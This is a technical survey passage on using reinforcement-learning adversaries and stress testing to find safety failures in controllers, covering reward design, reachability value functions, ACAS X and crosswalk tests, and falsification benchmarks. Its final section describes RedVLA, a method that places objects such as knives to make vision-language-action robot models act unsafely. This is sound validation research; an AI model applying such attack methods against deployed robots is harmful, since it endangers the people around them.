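When a system has too many state variables for a grid, a tester can still use reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. The adversary should maximize the exit probability P(τ ≤ N), but many common rewards measure something slightly different. An adversary trained on such a reward may learn to keep the system outside its limits for a long time, to bring it close to those limits without crossing them, or merely to stop the controller from performing its task.

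### Rewards for leaving and penalties for staying

The most direct reward is 1 at the step when the system leaves its safe set and 0 at every other step, with the run ending at the exit. Its expected discounted sum is

E[γ^τ]

where a run without an exit counts as 0. As γ approaches 1, this becomes the exit probability. For smaller γ, it is the probability that the exit comes before a random deadline that has a chance of 1 − γ of arriving at each step.

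Suppose plan A makes the system exit at step 2 with probability 0.5, and plan B makes it exit at step 20 with probability 0.9. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, plan A is worth 0.5 × 0.99² = 0.490 and plan B is worth 0.9 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.736, so the adversary learns plan B. With γ = 0.9, the values are 0.405 and 0.109, so it learns plan A, which causes an exit only half the time. Even a certain exit at step 20 would be worth only 0.122 at that γ. The two plans are worth the same when γ is about 0.968.

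The discount applies per step, so its effect also depends on the time step. With γ = 0.99, the value of an exit halves for every 69 steps it is delayed. That is 6.9 s in a simulator with steps of 0.1 s, but 0.69 s with steps of 0.01 s. A tester who makes the steps ten times shorter has to raise γ to about 0.999 to keep the same discount per second.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of this form for the opposite purpose, rewarding a controller once, when it first reaches a safe region. Discounting does not change the set of states from which a given policy has some chance of success. The same is true of exits, because γ^τ is positive whenever τ is finite. Discounting can therefore change which plan is best for the adversary, but any state from which a plan sometimes causes an exit still has a positive value under that plan.

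A tester can instead give the adversary a reward of −1 for every step until the exit. With discounting and no time limit, the expected return is −(1 − E[γ^τ])/(1 − γ), which ranks plans exactly as E[γ^τ] does. Without discounting, the adversary minimises the average number of steps before the exit, and the length of the run plays the role of the discount. The table counts a run without an exit at its full length.

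| Score | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit probability | 0.5 | 0.9 | B |
| E[γ^τ] with γ = 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.736 | B |
| E[γ^τ] with γ = 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.109 | A |
| Average steps before exit, 100-step runs | 51 | 28 | B |
| Average steps before exit, 30-step runs | 16 | 21 | A |

If a run also ends when the cart delivers its parts, the adversary can stop the step penalty early by helping the cart reach the bench. Applying the penalty for all the remaining steps after a delivery removes this incentive.

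Under either reward, all failed attempts earn the same amount. A run in which the cart stops 1 cm from the wall earns as much as one in which it stops 1 m away. Against a good controller, every run early in training may fail, and the adversary then has nothing to learn from.

### Counting violations and measuring margins

An adversary can also maximise the cumulative cost that a constrained Markov decision process limits:

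E[Σ γᵏ c(xₖ)]

where c is 1 outside the safe set and 0 inside. This favours long violations over likely ones. Suppose one plan always pushes the system out for a single step, and another succeeds in only one run in five but then keeps it out for 30 steps. Without discounting, the plans score 1 and 6, so the adversary prefers the one that usually fails. That may be right for an overheating motor, where damage builds up with time. For collisions, the run should end at the first violation, which turns the sum back into γ^τ.

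The probability of leaving the safe set is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. This bound is useful for training a controller, but an adversary can raise it without making exits any more likely.

The smallest margin gives credit for near misses. Here the adversary minimises

E[min over k of g(xₖ)]

If the simulator and controller are deterministic, each sequence of disturbances produces a single trajectory. The lowest margin the adversary can achieve is then negative exactly when some admissible sequence causes an exit, so minimising the margin finds an exit whenever one exists, provided the optimisation succeeds.

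When outcomes vary between runs, averaging each run's smallest margin can favour a plan that is less likely to cause an exit. Suppose one plan always drives the simulated cart 1 cm past the wall, and another drives it 2 m past in half the runs and leaves it 0.5 m short in the rest. Their averages are −0.01 and −0.75, so the adversary prefers the second plan, which has half the exit probability. Replacing negative margins with zero makes the depth of an exit irrelevant, but the adversary can still prefer a near miss to an exit. A plan that always stops the cart 1 cm short now scores 0.01, while one that causes a collision in half the runs and otherwise leaves the cart 0.5 m short scores 0.25. The adversary prefers the lower score, so it chooses the plan that never causes a collision.

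Standard algorithms maximize a sum of rewards, so they can't directly optimize the smallest margin of a run. One solution is to include the smallest margin so far in the state and reward the adversary at each step by the amount that minimum falls. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting margin minus the smallest margin of the run.

Rewarding the adversary with a margin function helps only if the function varies inside the safe set. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) uses a safety function that is zero wherever the system is within its limits and positive outside them. This function is enough to define the failure set, but an adversary rewarded with it gets no reward for a near miss.

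Systems with several limits need a margin function that combines them. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines one for a humanoid robot that has to stay upright and avoid a ball. With the signs reversed to match the convention used here, the margin is the smallest of three numbers. The first measures balance from the robot's height and body orientation. The second falls from 1 to 0 as the ball approaches, and the third is 1 until the ball hits the robot and −1 afterwards. An adversary trained to reduce such a minimum focuses on whichever part is lowest, so rescaling one part can change the kind of failure it pursues.

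### Requirements about the order of events

Some requirements concern timing, which no function of a single state can express. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, such as d ≥ 1, and can be combined with "not", "and" and "or". "Always" requires a statement to hold at every step of a time window, and "eventually" requires it to hold at at least one step. "Until" requires one statement to hold until another becomes true.

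A trajectory's robustness, ρ, is a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. Most of the rules for calculating it are short:

- For d ≥ 1, the robustness is d − 1.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in the window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

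Suppose that whenever the cart's distance d from the wall is less than 1 m, its speed v must fall to 0.5 m/s or less within 0.2 s. At every step, then, either d ≥ 1 or v ≤ 0.5 within two steps. The cart starts 1.1 m from the wall at 1 m/s and brakes fully against a full push, so it slows by 0.15 m/s at each step.

| Step | d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 1 | Highest 0.5 − v within two steps | Larger of the two |
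|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1000 | 1.00 | 0.1000 | −0.20 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | 1.0075 | 0.85 | 0.0075 | −0.05 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 0.9300 | 0.70 | −0.0700 | 0.10 | 0.1000 |
| 3 | 0.8675 | 0.55 | −0.1325 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |
| 4 | 0.8200 | 0.40 | −0.1800 | 0.40 | 0.4000 |

"Always" takes the smallest number in the last column, so ρ = 0.0075 and the cart just meets the requirement. If it had started 1 cm closer to the wall, ρ would be −0.0025. The cart would then violate the requirement but still stop about 0.76 m from the wall, well inside its safe set. A search can therefore find a violation of a temporal requirement without finding an exit from the safe set.

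For the requirement "always g(x) ≥ 0", robustness ρ is the smallest margin, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses when used as a reward. In this example, it also compares metres with metres per second, so changing the units can change which term determines the score. The adversary's reward is −ρ. Because ρ depends on the whole trajectory, the tester can give this reward at the end of the run. Giving it earlier requires adding memory to the state, in this case a record of how long the cart has been within 1 m of the wall at more than 0.5 m/s.

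### Why the controller's own reward is a poor guide

A tester may already have the controller's training reward, but an adversary trained to lower it may never cause a collision. Suppose the cart earns 1 for each step at the bench, arrives at step 50 and stays until the run ends at step 200, for a total of 150. The adversary can shift the distance reading by up to 30 cm. If it makes the reading too short throughout, the cart stops before the bench and earns nothing. If it waits until the cart is at the bench and then makes the reading too long, the cart hits the wall at step 100 with a total of 50. Stopping the cart early gives the lower total, so the adversary learns to do that instead of causing a collision.

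A collision penalty P in the controller's reward helps only if it is large enough. If a collision is certain, P has to exceed 50. If the attempt succeeds in one run out of four and otherwise leaves the cart working at the bench, the average total is 125 − P/4, so P has to exceed 500. Whether the test finds collisions then depends on a penalty chosen for training the controller. The reward may even rise as the system approaches an exit from the safe set. For example, a racing car that earns reward for speed may earn the most just before it leaves the track.

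In Rao and colleagues' method, the disturbance works against both the task and safety. It minimises a joint value capped by the safety value, so it mainly works against the task where the task value is lower. Which value is lower depends on the scale of g, which they adjust to match the scale of task returns.

Max-min optimal control can put violation strictly ahead of cost. Let J be the cost of a run to the controller, and consider

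max over w of min over u of J(u, w), subject to g(xₖ) ≥ 0 for all k

For each disturbance sequence w, the controller picks the inputs that minimize the cost while respecting the limits. If no such inputs exist, the minimum is over an empty set and counts as infinite. The adversary maximizes this minimum, so it chooses a disturbance that makes an exit unavoidable if it can, and compares costs only if it can't. Because the controller knows the whole disturbance in advance, no controller could have prevented an exit forced this way.

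A learning agent cannot use an infinite reward for causing an exit, but a large finite bonus M approximates one. If costs lie between 0 and C and nothing is random, any M above C makes the adversary prefer every exit to every outcome without one. When outcomes are random, raising the exit probability by 0.01 adds only 0.01M to the expected reward, so M must exceed 100C to guarantee that such an increase outweighs any difference in cost. Some testers add a term for how likely a disturbance is, so that the adversary favours plausible failures.

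### The discounted safety equation

When both players learn, they need estimates of the safety value function V. The undiscounted Isaacs equation defines V, but its update is not a contraction, so learning from arbitrary starting values can converge to a wrong solution. For example, if g is never below −5, the update leaves the constant functions −6 and −7 unchanged, so they stay 1 apart no matter how many times it runs.

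Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, point out this problem and repair it by discounting. They first consider the smallest discounted margin, min over k of γᵏg(xₖ), and reject it. Discounting should make distant events matter less, but it shrinks positive margins towards zero and so makes distant ones more likely to be the minimum. They therefore subtract an upper bound L on g before discounting and add it back afterwards:

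L + min over k of γᵏ (g(xₖ) − L)

The bracket is never positive, so discounting now raises distant margins. With U standing for the value minus L, the update is

U(x) = min{ g(x) − L, γ max over u of min over w of U(f(x, u, w)) }

Taking minima and maxima never increases the largest difference between two candidates, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. With γ = 0.9, any initial difference falls to a hundredth within 44 passes. For a frictionless cart that had to keep its position and speed within a box, Akametalu and colleagues started the iteration from zero everywhere and came within 0.0003 of the solution they had obtained from the usual start.

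Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the version that many later papers use. With an adversary added, it reads

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

One can read 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends now and scores its present margin. Along a single trajectory, the equation works out as

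V(x₀) = min over t of [ (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ g(xₖ) + γᵗ g(xₜ) ]

where the sum covers the steps before t. Each candidate is a weighted average of the margins up to step t, so comfortable margins early on can hide a later violation.

For example, suppose the margin is 1 for steps 0 to 19 and −0.2 at step 20, where the run ends. The smallest margin is −0.2, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted value is 0.182 − 0.164, or about 0.02, so the starting state looks safe although the exit is certain. With γ = 0.999, the value is −0.18. For these margins and γ = 0.99, the starting state's value is positive whenever the exit comes after step 18, so the equation misses those exits. Akametalu and colleagues' formula gives the same 0.02 if L is 1, but 0.75 if L is 5. Its distortion depends on the largest margin anywhere in the state space, even if the trajectory never goes there.

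Both formulas can only raise the value. If a solver has computed it exactly, a negative value still proves that the adversary can force an exit, but a positive value does not prove safety. Akametalu and colleagues therefore bracket the true boundary. Every state with a value of zero or less is lost, and every lost state has a value of at most L(1 − e^(−λT)), where λ is the discount rate and T is the longest time that optimal play takes to reach its smallest margin. In one of their cart tests, λ was 0.1 and T was 2, so a state with a value between 0 and 0.18L could be either safe or lost.

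The distortion disappears as γ approaches 1. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) proves this for every fixed policy, and Rao and colleagues identify the states that their policy keeps safe only in this limit. But the result guarantees nothing at γ = 0.99, and convergence slows as γ rises. Reducing an initial difference to a hundredth of its size takes up to 459 passes with γ = 0.99 and up to 4,603 with γ = 0.999.

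In practice, discounting may not be the largest source of error. Chen and colleagues trained value functions for fixed walking controllers on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, using random events to push the robot towards failure. They compared their own method with a discounted one whose γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. Of the states from which the robot later failed, the discounted method classified 49 per cent as safe on flat ground, 60 per cent on rough ground and 60 per cent with obstacles. Their method misclassified 0.2, 6.5 and 6.1 per cent respectively.

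The discounted method looks one step ahead and relies on the network's estimate of the next state. The method of Chen and colleagues takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, with a mean of about 100, and uses the network's estimate at the end only with a certain probability, which makes the update a contraction without discounting the margins. However, an undiscounted version that also looked only one step ahead did about as badly as the discounted method, with errors of 47, 60 and 60 per cent. One-step updates are slow to pass information about a failure back to earlier states, which explains most of the gap in this experiment.

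When people pushed a real robot, the error rates were 20 per cent for their method and 45 per cent for the discounted one. When people threw balls at it, the rates were 31 and 72 per cent. The method of Chen and colleagues is also exact only in the limit as the average look-ahead grows without bound. With a finite average look-ahead, even its exact solution errs in the same direction as discounting and can make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable.

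### Updates that keep the exact set

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, return to the smallest discounted margin, the form that Akametalu and colleagues rejected. In their main formulation, a single agent drives the state into a target. With the failure set as the target, its value function in discrete time is

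W(x) = min over input sequences of min over k of γᵏ g(xₖ)

Since γᵏ is positive, discounting cannot change the sign of any margin, and W(x) is negative exactly when some input sequence causes an exit. For the trajectory that leaves its limits at step 20, the smallest discounted margin is 0.818 × (−0.2), or −0.16, which has the right sign. The update is

W(x) = min{ g(x), γ min over u of W(f(x, u)) }

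El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the continuous-time version is a contraction with W as its only solution. They assume bounded inputs, dynamics that do not change over time, and a bounded margin function. The dynamics and the margin must also vary smoothly enough with the state. The proof covers only one player, and they leave disturbances to future work. A tester can still use the result if the controller is fixed and its response is smooth enough, because the adversary then supplies the only input.

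The score's sign is exact, but the score loses information about near misses. Suppose a trajectory comes within 0.1 of its limit at step 5 and is 1 away from it at step 300, where the run ends. With γ = 0.99, the discounted margins are 0.095 and 0.049, so the score comes from the later, harmless moment. Without a time limit, the discounted margins shrink to zero, so the value is exactly 0 for every state from which no exit is possible and negative for all others.

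Slow exits are also hard to detect. An exit at step 500 with a margin of −0.2 has a discounted value of −0.0013, which a neural network with an error of 0.01 cannot reliably distinguish from zero. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also object that discounting shrinks values over long horizons and leaves little room for classification errors.

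El-Hajj and colleagues tested their update on two small systems with known dynamics. On the frictionless cart, the trained network closely matched a reference solution, but the cart could reach the target from every state, so there was no boundary to compare. The second system was a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer, and it had to avoid a disc. Plots show the learned boundary close to that of an undiscounted reference solution over a long but finite time horizon. The paper gives no numerical error for the boundary and does not settle whether training with a neural network always converges, because fitting the network after each update can undo the contraction.

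*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac and colleagues' version for adding discounting ad hoc. According to El-Hajj and colleagues, work on this relationship has used a cost that accumulates along the trajectory, which also keeps the exact set and gives a contraction. For example, if the constraint cost c is zero inside the safe set and positive outside, its discounted total is positive exactly when the trajectory leaves the set. The expected value E[γ^τ], where τ is the exit time, is also positive exactly when there is some chance of an exit. A tester who only wants to know whether an exit is possible against a fixed controller can therefore use an ordinary additive reward.

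Another option is to limit the time horizon. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) covers games with a disturbance and learns values over a bounded horizon, working backwards from its end. The undiscounted values then need no contraction, but the result does not cover exits after the horizon.

Wang and Zhang replace values with sets. They start with all states that break no limit, K₀, and repeatedly keep those from which some action leads back into the current set with probability one:

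Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ ∩ { x : some action leads from x into Kₙ with probability one }

This is a one-player form of the deletion procedure for grids. A network learns each new set from recorded transitions. Its training labels are 1 or 0 at any horizon, so distant failures count as much as early ones. If K₀ is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously, the exact sets shrink to the set of states from which the controller can stay within its limits forever.

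The guarantee for the learned sets also requires a deterministic system, small errors in the network's probability estimates, and recorded behaviour that takes safe actions often enough. Wang and Zhang compared the learned sets with an independent solution for a Dubins car and tested the resulting controllers on 17 robot and driving tasks. The controllers met the average cost limit on every task. The procedure never restores a state it has wrongly deleted, and one wrong deletion can cause others. It may also delete a state only because the recorded data contain too few safe actions from it, so a deletion does not prove that an exit is unavoidable.

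## Searching for exits from a finished controller

Once a tester has chosen the adversary's reward, the search is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the fixed controller as part of the simulated environment and the disturbance as the agent's action. Much of the tester's judgement goes into deciding which disturbances the adversary may apply, because an exit matters only if the disturbance that causes it is realistic.

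### Setting up the search

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes three set-ups. In one, a neural network balances a pole on a cart, and the adversary adds a force to the cart at every step. In another, a car approaches a crosswalk, and the adversary moves a pedestrian and sets the errors in the car's sensors. The third tests software that keeps aircraft apart, and the adversary picks only the seeds that start the simulator's random number generators.

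A force is the easiest of these to interpret. Controlling the pedestrian and the sensors together can expose failures that neither would cause alone, but the tester has to replay each exit with one of them switched off to see which mattered. Seeds suit large simulators whose internals the tester cannot access, but neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the adversary cannot learn that a slightly stronger push works slightly better.

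The simplest limit on a disturbance is a fixed range, such as ±0.5 m/s² for the pushes on the cart. The tester can then state exactly which disturbances the adversary was allowed, but a full push at every step counts as no less plausible than a single full push. A probability distribution over disturbances ranks exits by plausibility, but it has to be accurate for rare disturbances, which have the least data.

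The tester also decides how often the adversary may change its inputs. In a 30-second run with two inputs, the search must find 6 numbers if the inputs can change every 10 seconds, and 60 if they can change every second. Longer intervals make the search easier but exclude any exit that requires the inputs to change faster.

An adversary trained from one starting state may be useless from another. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore train a single network for a range of crosswalk scenarios, in which the car starts 26.25 to 43.75 m away at 8.34 to 13.96 m/s. Each training run begins at a random point in the range. The network receives the starting state and its own previous action, and its memory carries information from step to step. It doesn't need the simulator's internal state, because the starting state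 and past actions determine that state if the adversary controls everything random in the simulation.

### Falsification with deep reinforcement learning

Falsification is the search for one trajectory that violates a stated requirement. Many tools treat it as an optimisation problem. They choose the input signal for a whole run, simulate the run, and compute its robustness ρ, which is negative if the run violates the requirement. Then they adjust the whole signal. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Akazaki, Liu and colleagues, 2018) instead uses an agent to choose the input piece by piece, so that the agent can react to the system during the run.

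The method handles requirements of the form "always φ". The agent holds each input for a fixed interval, observes the system's output and receives the reward exp(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the robustness of φ at that moment. After each run, the program checks whether the trajectory violates the requirement. If it does, the program returns the input signal. Otherwise, the agent starts another run, up to a set number of runs.

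The exponential is meant to make a sum of rewards behave like the smallest ρ of the run. When ρ is strongly negative, exp(−ρ) is so large that the worst moment dominates the total. Whether this works depends on the units. Over 100 steps, a near miss with ρ = 0.1 throughout gets a total reward of −9.5, while a violation with ρ = 1 at 99 steps and −1 at the other gets −60.9, so the agent prefers the near miss. In units that make every ρ ten times larger, the near miss gets −63 and the violation about 21,900. But when the units make ρ large, the reward is almost exactly −1 at both ρ = 20 and ρ = 50, so the agent gets almost no information about which is closer to a violation.

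Akazaki and colleagues tested the method on a model of a car's automatic transmission, with throttle and brake as inputs and vehicle speed, engine speed and gear as outputs. They compared two reinforcement learning algorithms, A3C (an actor-critic algorithm) and DDQN (which learns a Q-function), with two older search methods, simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method. Simulated annealing makes random changes to the input signal and gradually becomes less likely to accept changes that make the result worse. The cross-entropy method samples many signals, fits a distribution to the best ones and samples again from that distribution. Each method made 20 attempts to violate each of nine requirements, with up to 200 simulations per attempt. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for three of the requirements.

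| Requirement | A3C | DDQN | Simulated annealing | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed never exceeds a limit | 65 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Engine speed never stays high for 20 s outside fourth gear | 95 | 100 | 15 | 5 |
| After a shift into first gear, the car stays in it for about a second | 75 | 10 | 20 | 85 |

The number of simulations needed differed by a statistically significant amount on six requirements. A learning algorithm was best on five, and the cross-entropy method was best on the other, the first-gear rule. Akazaki and colleagues suggest that learning helps less on this rule because gears take only discrete values. They also observe that DDQN tends to choose extreme inputs, which do not violate the rule.

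The results use the best input interval for each method and requirement, and do not count the simulations run to find it. For three requirements, the learning algorithms did not finish within five days when they could change the input every time unit.

### Comparison with other search methods

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, compares falsification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists six tools, none of which trains a deep reinforcement learning agent. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, including a new actor-critic tool, CRLFal, that does. CRLFal's reward at each step measures how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation, which gives the agent more guidance than ρ alone.

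Each tool had ten attempts per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, although CRLFal used at most 100. The table shows some results for inputs in a fixed format. Each entry gives the number of successful attempts, then the average number of simulations they took. ForeSee combines a tree search over the parts of a requirement with numerical optimisation, and GLLMPro uses a large language model, GPT-5, to suggest inputs.

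| Requirement | Uniform random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| After a shift into third gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 (1.5) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) |
| The same for fourth gear | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) |
| If engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
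| A timing rule for the gaps in a line of five cars | 10 (37) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) |

The results for CRLFal cover 16 requirements, all on the transmission and the line of cars. It succeeded in every attempt on 15 of them and in eight out of ten on the other. It did better than uniform random sampling on 13 of the 16. However, random sampling also succeeded in every attempt on 13, so most of these problems can be solved without a learning adversary. Learning does help on the requirement in the first row of the table, where random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, while CRLFal needed 31 simulations on average.

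GLLMPro found a violation of the same requirement with its first simulation in every attempt. Its prompts keep the original signal names, so the language model can use general knowledge about throttles to make the car go fast with little searching. This knowledge helps less with the fourth-gear rule, on which GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as random sampling.

Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner, because the tools cover different sets of requirements and some need tuning for each experiment. The organisers replay each submitted input to check that it violates the requirement. They could not confirm some violations reported by one tool, FalCAuN, which examines the signals only at coarse intervals and misses what happens in between.

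### Searching for the most likely failure

A falsification tool may return a violation that would almost never happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that in many domains some failure is nearly always reachable, since an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment. Their method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most probable trajectory that ends in failure:

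maximise ∏ p(wₖ | xₖ) subject to the run ending in an exit

Here p(wₖ | xₖ) is the probability density of disturbance wₖ in state xₖ. Since a learning agent maximises a sum, the reward uses logarithms:

- At each step before the end of the run, the adversary receives log p(wₖ | xₖ).
- If the run ends in an exit, it receives a constant R, which is zero or more.
- If the run ends without an exit, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure.

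Without discounting, the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product. If R is far enough above −d, the adversary first looks for an exit and then for a more likely one. Making a failure worse does not increase its reward.

The cart whose controller makes no allowance for pushes approaches the wall at 3 m/s and brakes fully from 2.45 m. A steady push of 0.163 m/s² is just enough to cause a collision. If the push at each step follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 m/s², the most likely collision comes from a push that starts at about 0.25 m/s² and fades to zero as the cart slows, because an early push raises the speed for the rest of the stop. This sequence has about four times the probability density of the steady push.

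Probability densities depend on units, which can distort the search when exits happen at different times. If pushes are measured in m/s², the density at the mean is 2.0, so each extra step can add up to 0.69 (ln 2.0) to the adversary's total, which favors delaying the collision. In cm/s², the density is 0.02 and each extra step subtracts at least 3.9, which favors an earlier collision.

The crosswalk set-up of Koren and colleagues avoids this by using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from its mean in standard deviations. This distance is zero for the most typical disturbance, whatever the units. But it changes which failures count as likely. It gives one push of two standard deviations the same total penalty as two pushes of one standard deviation each, whereas the log-probability penalizes the single push twice as much as the two smaller pushes combined.

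### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. They had it only as a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden, so their adversary controlled the simulator through its seeds. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences by repeating these steps:

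1. Reset the simulator and follow a path through the tree. At a point visited N times, add a new random seed if there are fewer than 0.5N^0.85 seeds to choose from. After 100 visits, this allows about 25.
2. Choose the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the average total reward that followed it, n is how often the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials.
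3. On reaching a point outside the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Update Q along the path, and save the sequence if it is the best so far.

Random seeds make the simulator draw disturbances from their usual distribution, so the search mostly combines ordinary disturbances into unusual sequences.

A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following instructions. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The sensors had no noise.

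The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs for each encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs for each. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none. Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the adversary then selected the pilots' behaviour, so these figures are not accident rates.

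In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot had responded to the first instruction. A pilot told to climb then started climbing from below the other aircraft. Most near collisions had more than one cause, such as a badly timed crossing combined with both aircraft turning towards each other.

Some encounters between three aircraft revealed a design problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three pilots were then told to follow the same climb rate, so the aircraft gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

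The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the model of the pilots. In some of the near collisions, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or descended towards another that was about to pass. ACAS X gives pilots an early warning of nearby traffic, which makes such manoeuvres less likely, but the simulator left this warning out. Lee and colleagues therefore believe that these cases are even rarer than their model predicts.

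A differential version of the method looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. It runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with its predecessor, TCAS. The adversary receives R if the tested system fails and −R if the other one does. The reward also falls with the tested system's miss distance, rises with the other's, and includes the log-probabilities of both runs.

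Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. With ACAS X as the tested system, 28 of these 27,000 runs, from 10 encounters, contained a near collision. With TCAS, 39 runs from 22 encounters did. Comparing the number of encounters is fairer because runs from the same encounter can be very similar.

The search also showed where ACAS X, the newer system, is weaker than TCAS. It tends to issue instructions later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In the large simulation studies that Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS X still lowers the probability of a near collision by 17 to 54 per cent.

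A difference in outcome can come from the disturbances rather than the software, however, because the same seed can produce different disturbances once the aircraft fly differently in the two copies. A tester can check for this by replaying the recorded disturbances with both systems. The adversary can also earn reward by moving the aircraft in the comparison run further apart, which does not help make the tested system fail. Capping the reward for that separation would remove the incentive.

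### Unavoidable and repeated failures

An adversary that looks for likely failures often finds ones the controller could not have avoided, and it may keep finding the same kind. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) changes the reward to address each problem.

To account for unavoidable collisions, the researchers used a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules define a minimum safe distance between road users and a proper response when they get closer than that, such as braking at or above a certain rate. A collision counted as a failure only if the car responded improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run.

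Corso and colleagues tested this on a car approaching a crosswalk with one pedestrian. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every collision, and in most it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors caused the car to keep driving when the pedestrian walked out in front of it.

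For runs without a qualifying collision, the new reward uses the fraction of improper steps instead of the miss distance. The paper's formula subtracts this fraction, which would discourage the adversary from causing improper behaviour, but the accompanying explanation implies the opposite. The fraction also gives less guidance than a distance. Under the rules, a response is improper only when a collision is imminent, so all runs without danger receive the same penalty.

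Such rules assign blame by convention. A car can follow all of them and still fail to make a manoeuvre that would have prevented the collision. The safety value function V can reveal such a mistake, but it is hard to compute for large systems, whereas the rules are easy to check at any step.

Corso and colleagues gave the adversary a bonus for failures unlike those it had already found. They measured the difference between two trajectories by dividing each into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between the centres of corresponding segments. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians and asked for 25 failures. With the original reward, all 25 were cases in which a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. With the bonus and the same number of search iterations, 15 were of this kind. In 4 others, the front car did not brake enough for a pedestrian,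 and in the remaining 6, the second car followed the first too closely.

The bonus rewards differences in position, but failures in different positions may have the same cause. If the car brakes too late for pedestrians coming from the left and from the right, the trajectories differ but the fault is the same. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work.

### Robots that follow written instructions

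*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It searches for an object position that makes the robot do something unsafe. The adversary adds one object, such as a knife or a cup, to the scene before the run starts and leaves the instruction unchanged. The search doesn't need reinforcement learning because it only has to find a position on a horizontal plane.

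RedVLA begins with recordings of the robot doing its task undisturbed. It marks the regions where the arm travels, grasps or shakes, and places the object in one of them. It then runs the robot and finds the point on the arm's path closest to the object. If the aim is to make the robot grasp the object, it instead uses the nearest point where the gripper closed. It moves the object 1 cm towards that point and tries again, stopping when the robot causes the intended violation or after ten iterations. The object therefore moves at most about 10 cm.

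Zhang and colleagues tested six models on simulated household tasks. The intended violation occurred in 64.9 per cent of runs for OpenVLA, the lowest rate, and 95.5 per cent for π0.5, the highest. Models that were better at their tasks tended to be easier to attack. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1 per cent of ordinary tasks and had a violation rate of 90.5 per cent, compared with 76.5 and 64.9 per cent for OpenVLA. A robot that reaches the dangerous object less often has fewer chances to cause harm with it.

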